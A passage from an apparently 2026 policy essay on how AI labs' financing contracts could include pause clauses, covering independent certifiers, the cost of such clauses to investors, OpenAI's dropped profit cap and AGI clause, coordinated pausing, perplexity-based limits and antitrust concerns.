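Some outsiders already work inside frontier labs. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the evaluators will come from several organisations and see what the company's own risk teams see. Amodei writes that the evaluators had started work by November. Evaluators already inside the lab could confirm a danger within days, while an outside firm might need weeks to learn how the lab works.

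A lab may be able to obtain a certificate without revealing its secrets, since a certificate needs little more than a yes or a no. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR could still freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk and say how far they depended on undisclosed evidence.

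The harder problem is that the evidence for a pause may be inconclusive. METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. A contract could give the lab the benefit of the doubt for 30 days and require stronger evidence after that. The lab could then pause before proving its case, and an investor would lose little from a month's delay.

Contract deadlines should be suspended from the day the lab pauses, not the day the certificate arrives. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that both technical staff and leaders of a possible government-run project be able to call an emergency pause. The project would then need positive evidence of safety before moving to its next stage. A lab could borrow both ideas, though an investor would want to know how many engineers must agree before a $60 billion revenue target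 is suspended.

A certifier that the lab hires and pays each year may hesitate to refuse a claim, and one that the investor hires may refuse too many. The lab and investor could instead choose the certifier together when they sign, split its fee and appoint it for several years. They would also have to let the certifier decide when the pause ends. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting a higher standard for resuming than for stopping. This would prevent a lab from restarting after a small fix, but would also make pauses longer and more expensive for investors.

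### What investors would charge

A pause clause takes away part of the investor's abandonment option. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a certified pause before a $5 billion tranche falls due, and a pause would reduce the value of the promised shares from $5 billion to $3.5 billion. The clause would require the investor to pay even after a pause, when it could otherwise refuse. It would therefore be paying $5 billion for shares worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = $4.85 billion on average, and would want about 3 per cent more of them to break even.

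That is a small cost for a large lab. If a young lab had a 40 per cent chance of pausing, and a pause would cut the value of its shares to $2 billion, their average value would be $3.8 billion and the investor would want 32 per cent more shares. The protection would therefore be most expensive for the labs that need it most.

Asking for the clause could also worry investors, since a lab that expects trouble has more reason to want it. Investors would learn nothing from the request if every lab made it. American venture lawyers already work from shared model documents, and if those included a standard pause clause, founders would not have to ask for one individually.

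Directors' duties to shareholders are not a serious obstacle. Gad Weiss argues in the ECGI article that even directors of an ordinary company can defend safety measures as protecting its long-term value, and that courts would probably respect their judgement. Paying 3 per cent more for protection against a forced sale of shares looks like a normal business decision.

### Keeping the promise when money is short

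The parties who sign a contract can agree to change it. Suppose a lab that needs cash finds an investor who will pay 10 per cent more per share if the pause clause is removed. Both would gain from removing it, and the people it protects have no say. OpenAI's history suggests that the parties' ability to change the terms is a bigger weakness than any fault in the drafting.

In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Such a cap can make investors more cautious. Suppose an investor's stake will certainly be worth $8 billion if the company is careful, while a gamble offers a 30 per cent chance of $40 billion and otherwise nothing. Without a cap, the gamble is worth $12 billion on average, so the investor prefers it. With a cap of $10 billion, the gamble is worth $3 billion on average, so the investor prefers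 that the company be careful.

Weiss doubts that caps work that well. Large technology companies often invest for reasons other than profit, such as selling computing power, and a cap on their returns doesn't weaken those motives. An owner close to the cap also gains little from a safety measure that costs money now and makes the company more valuable later.

Investors got rid of OpenAI's cap on their returns before it was ever tested. Their funding in 2024 and 2025 depended partly on the company's reorganisation, and the company that emerged in October 2025 gives shareholders ordinary, unlimited returns. Staged financing thus removed a safeguard directly, without a pause or accident prompting the change.

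OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft limited Microsoft's rights once OpenAI achieved AGI, and in October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of experts would have to verify any claim that OpenAI had done so. The panel was close to the independent certifier a pause clause would need. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) records that the AGI clause, too, was no longer in effect by April 2026.

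A pause clause would last longer if a third party had to approve its removal. The OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could hold that right, although the people they oversee could put pressure on them. At the least, the lab could promise to announce any change to the clause 60 days before it took effect, which would give staff and journalists time to question a change that made pausing more expensive.

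### Promises and investments that involve rivals

All these terms reduce what a lab loses to its investors and suppliers. They do nothing about a competitor that carries on.

OpenAI addressed that problem in its 2018 charter by promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise would have replaced competition with cooperation when racing was most dangerous.

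OpenAI's earlier promise to help a rival that shared its values was also vague and unenforceable. OpenAI would have judged for itself whether a rival shared those values, and it would have had to explain to investors why it was giving its work to another company. OpenAI's current statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), omits the promise, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. It says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

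Investors who own shares in several labs have a financial reason to mind a pause at one of them less. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose a pause costs one lab $40 billion in value, and $25 billion of that moves to the other. An investor who owns 10 per cent of only the paused lab loses $4 billion, while an investor who owns 10 per cent of both loses $1.5 billion.

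These investors could also offer the same pause clause to every lab they fund, so that no lab would pay more for capital because it had asked for one. But all three sell chips or computing power, and a general slowdown might cost them more in lost orders than they would save from avoiding accidents. Shared ownership can also weaken competition in ways unrelated to safety. Economists have argued for years about whether airlines with the same large shareholders charge higher fares.

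### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett's 2023 proposal would make frontier AI developers pause together when one developer's model shows dangerous capabilities. Testers check each frontier model for these capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models, restricts access to those already on sale and stops publishing related research. The other developers are told and do the same with their own similar models. They all resume only once there are adequate safeguards against the dangerous capability.

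The proposal comes in four versions. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, hire the same auditor, or be required to pause by law. Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor especially promising because it would apply the same tests to every lab and could tell the others about a failed test. They warn that a developer bound by a contract with other labs could ignore the pause and pay the penalty. If a three-month head start were worth $8 billion and the penalty were $2 billion, the developer would gain $6 billion by breaking the contract.

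They also foresee a new kind of false pause. If different auditors tested different labs, a lagging lab might want to fail its test so that the others had to wait while it caught up. An investor in the leading lab would object to this far more than to a weak excuse from a failing start-up.

Financing contracts would need to fit the scheme. The sample clause above requires the certifier to confirm a danger in the company's own product, so a lab that stopped because a rival's model had failed would get no protection and could lose its $5 billion for cooperating. Adding "or a similar product of another developer" would solve this, but it would also make the clause more likely to take effect and so raise its price.

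### Limits based on a shared measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Under the proposal, a lab would not go below a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

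A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. An investor could not base a contract on the proposal until somebody had settled these points.

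Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) thinks perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Perplexity covers only pretraining, and a lab can then make a model far better at coding or science through reinforcement learning. He also thinks the measure is easy to game, and expects a limit on it to push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

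These faults would matter in a financing contract too. A clause that suspended deadlines whenever a lab reached a perplexity limit would be easy to apply, since nobody would have to argue about what counts as dangerous. But a lab could stay just short of the limit, keep improving its model by other means and never have to pause. A perplexity score would work better as one piece of evidence for the certifier than as a replacement for the certifier.

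### The antitrust problem

Rivals who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that an agreement to slow down would make subscriptions worth less. Their main evidence of an agreement is that on 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with it.

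Public approval of an essay is weak evidence of a binding deal, and at least two of the companies kept releasing models that autumn. But a lawsuit can deter cooperation even if it fails, because executives who expect a court to read their messages may avoid discussing a shared danger.

Officials in Washington have been skeptical of the labs' request for an exemption from antitrust law. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both the exemption and more regulation (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request a ruse.

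It is reasonable to be suspicious when two leading labs agree not to improve their products. The agreement can protect their profits as well as the public, and a small rival that had to stop with them might never catch up. People disagree mostly about whether the two motives can be distinguished under current law. Schnabel and Crane's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) supports a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that labs already have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver implies. Most experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted clearer guidance from regulators.

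Huamani writes that the people suing the labs don't object if each company decides separately to slow its own work. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't oppose the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules. Pachocki's plan may qualify as separate decisions because each lab would adopt the common limits for itself, though a court might still ask how the labs came to have the same limits.

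A pause clause between one lab and one investor should carry less antitrust risk, since it leaves the lab free to pause or continue regardless of what its rivals do. An investor who offered the same clause to several labs would have to be more careful. Courts can find an illegal agreement among competitors who never speak to each other if a shared business partner passes assurances between them. Amazon could probably tell both OpenAI and Anthropic that it will pay their next instalment even if they pause, but telling each that the other had promised to pause would be much riskier.
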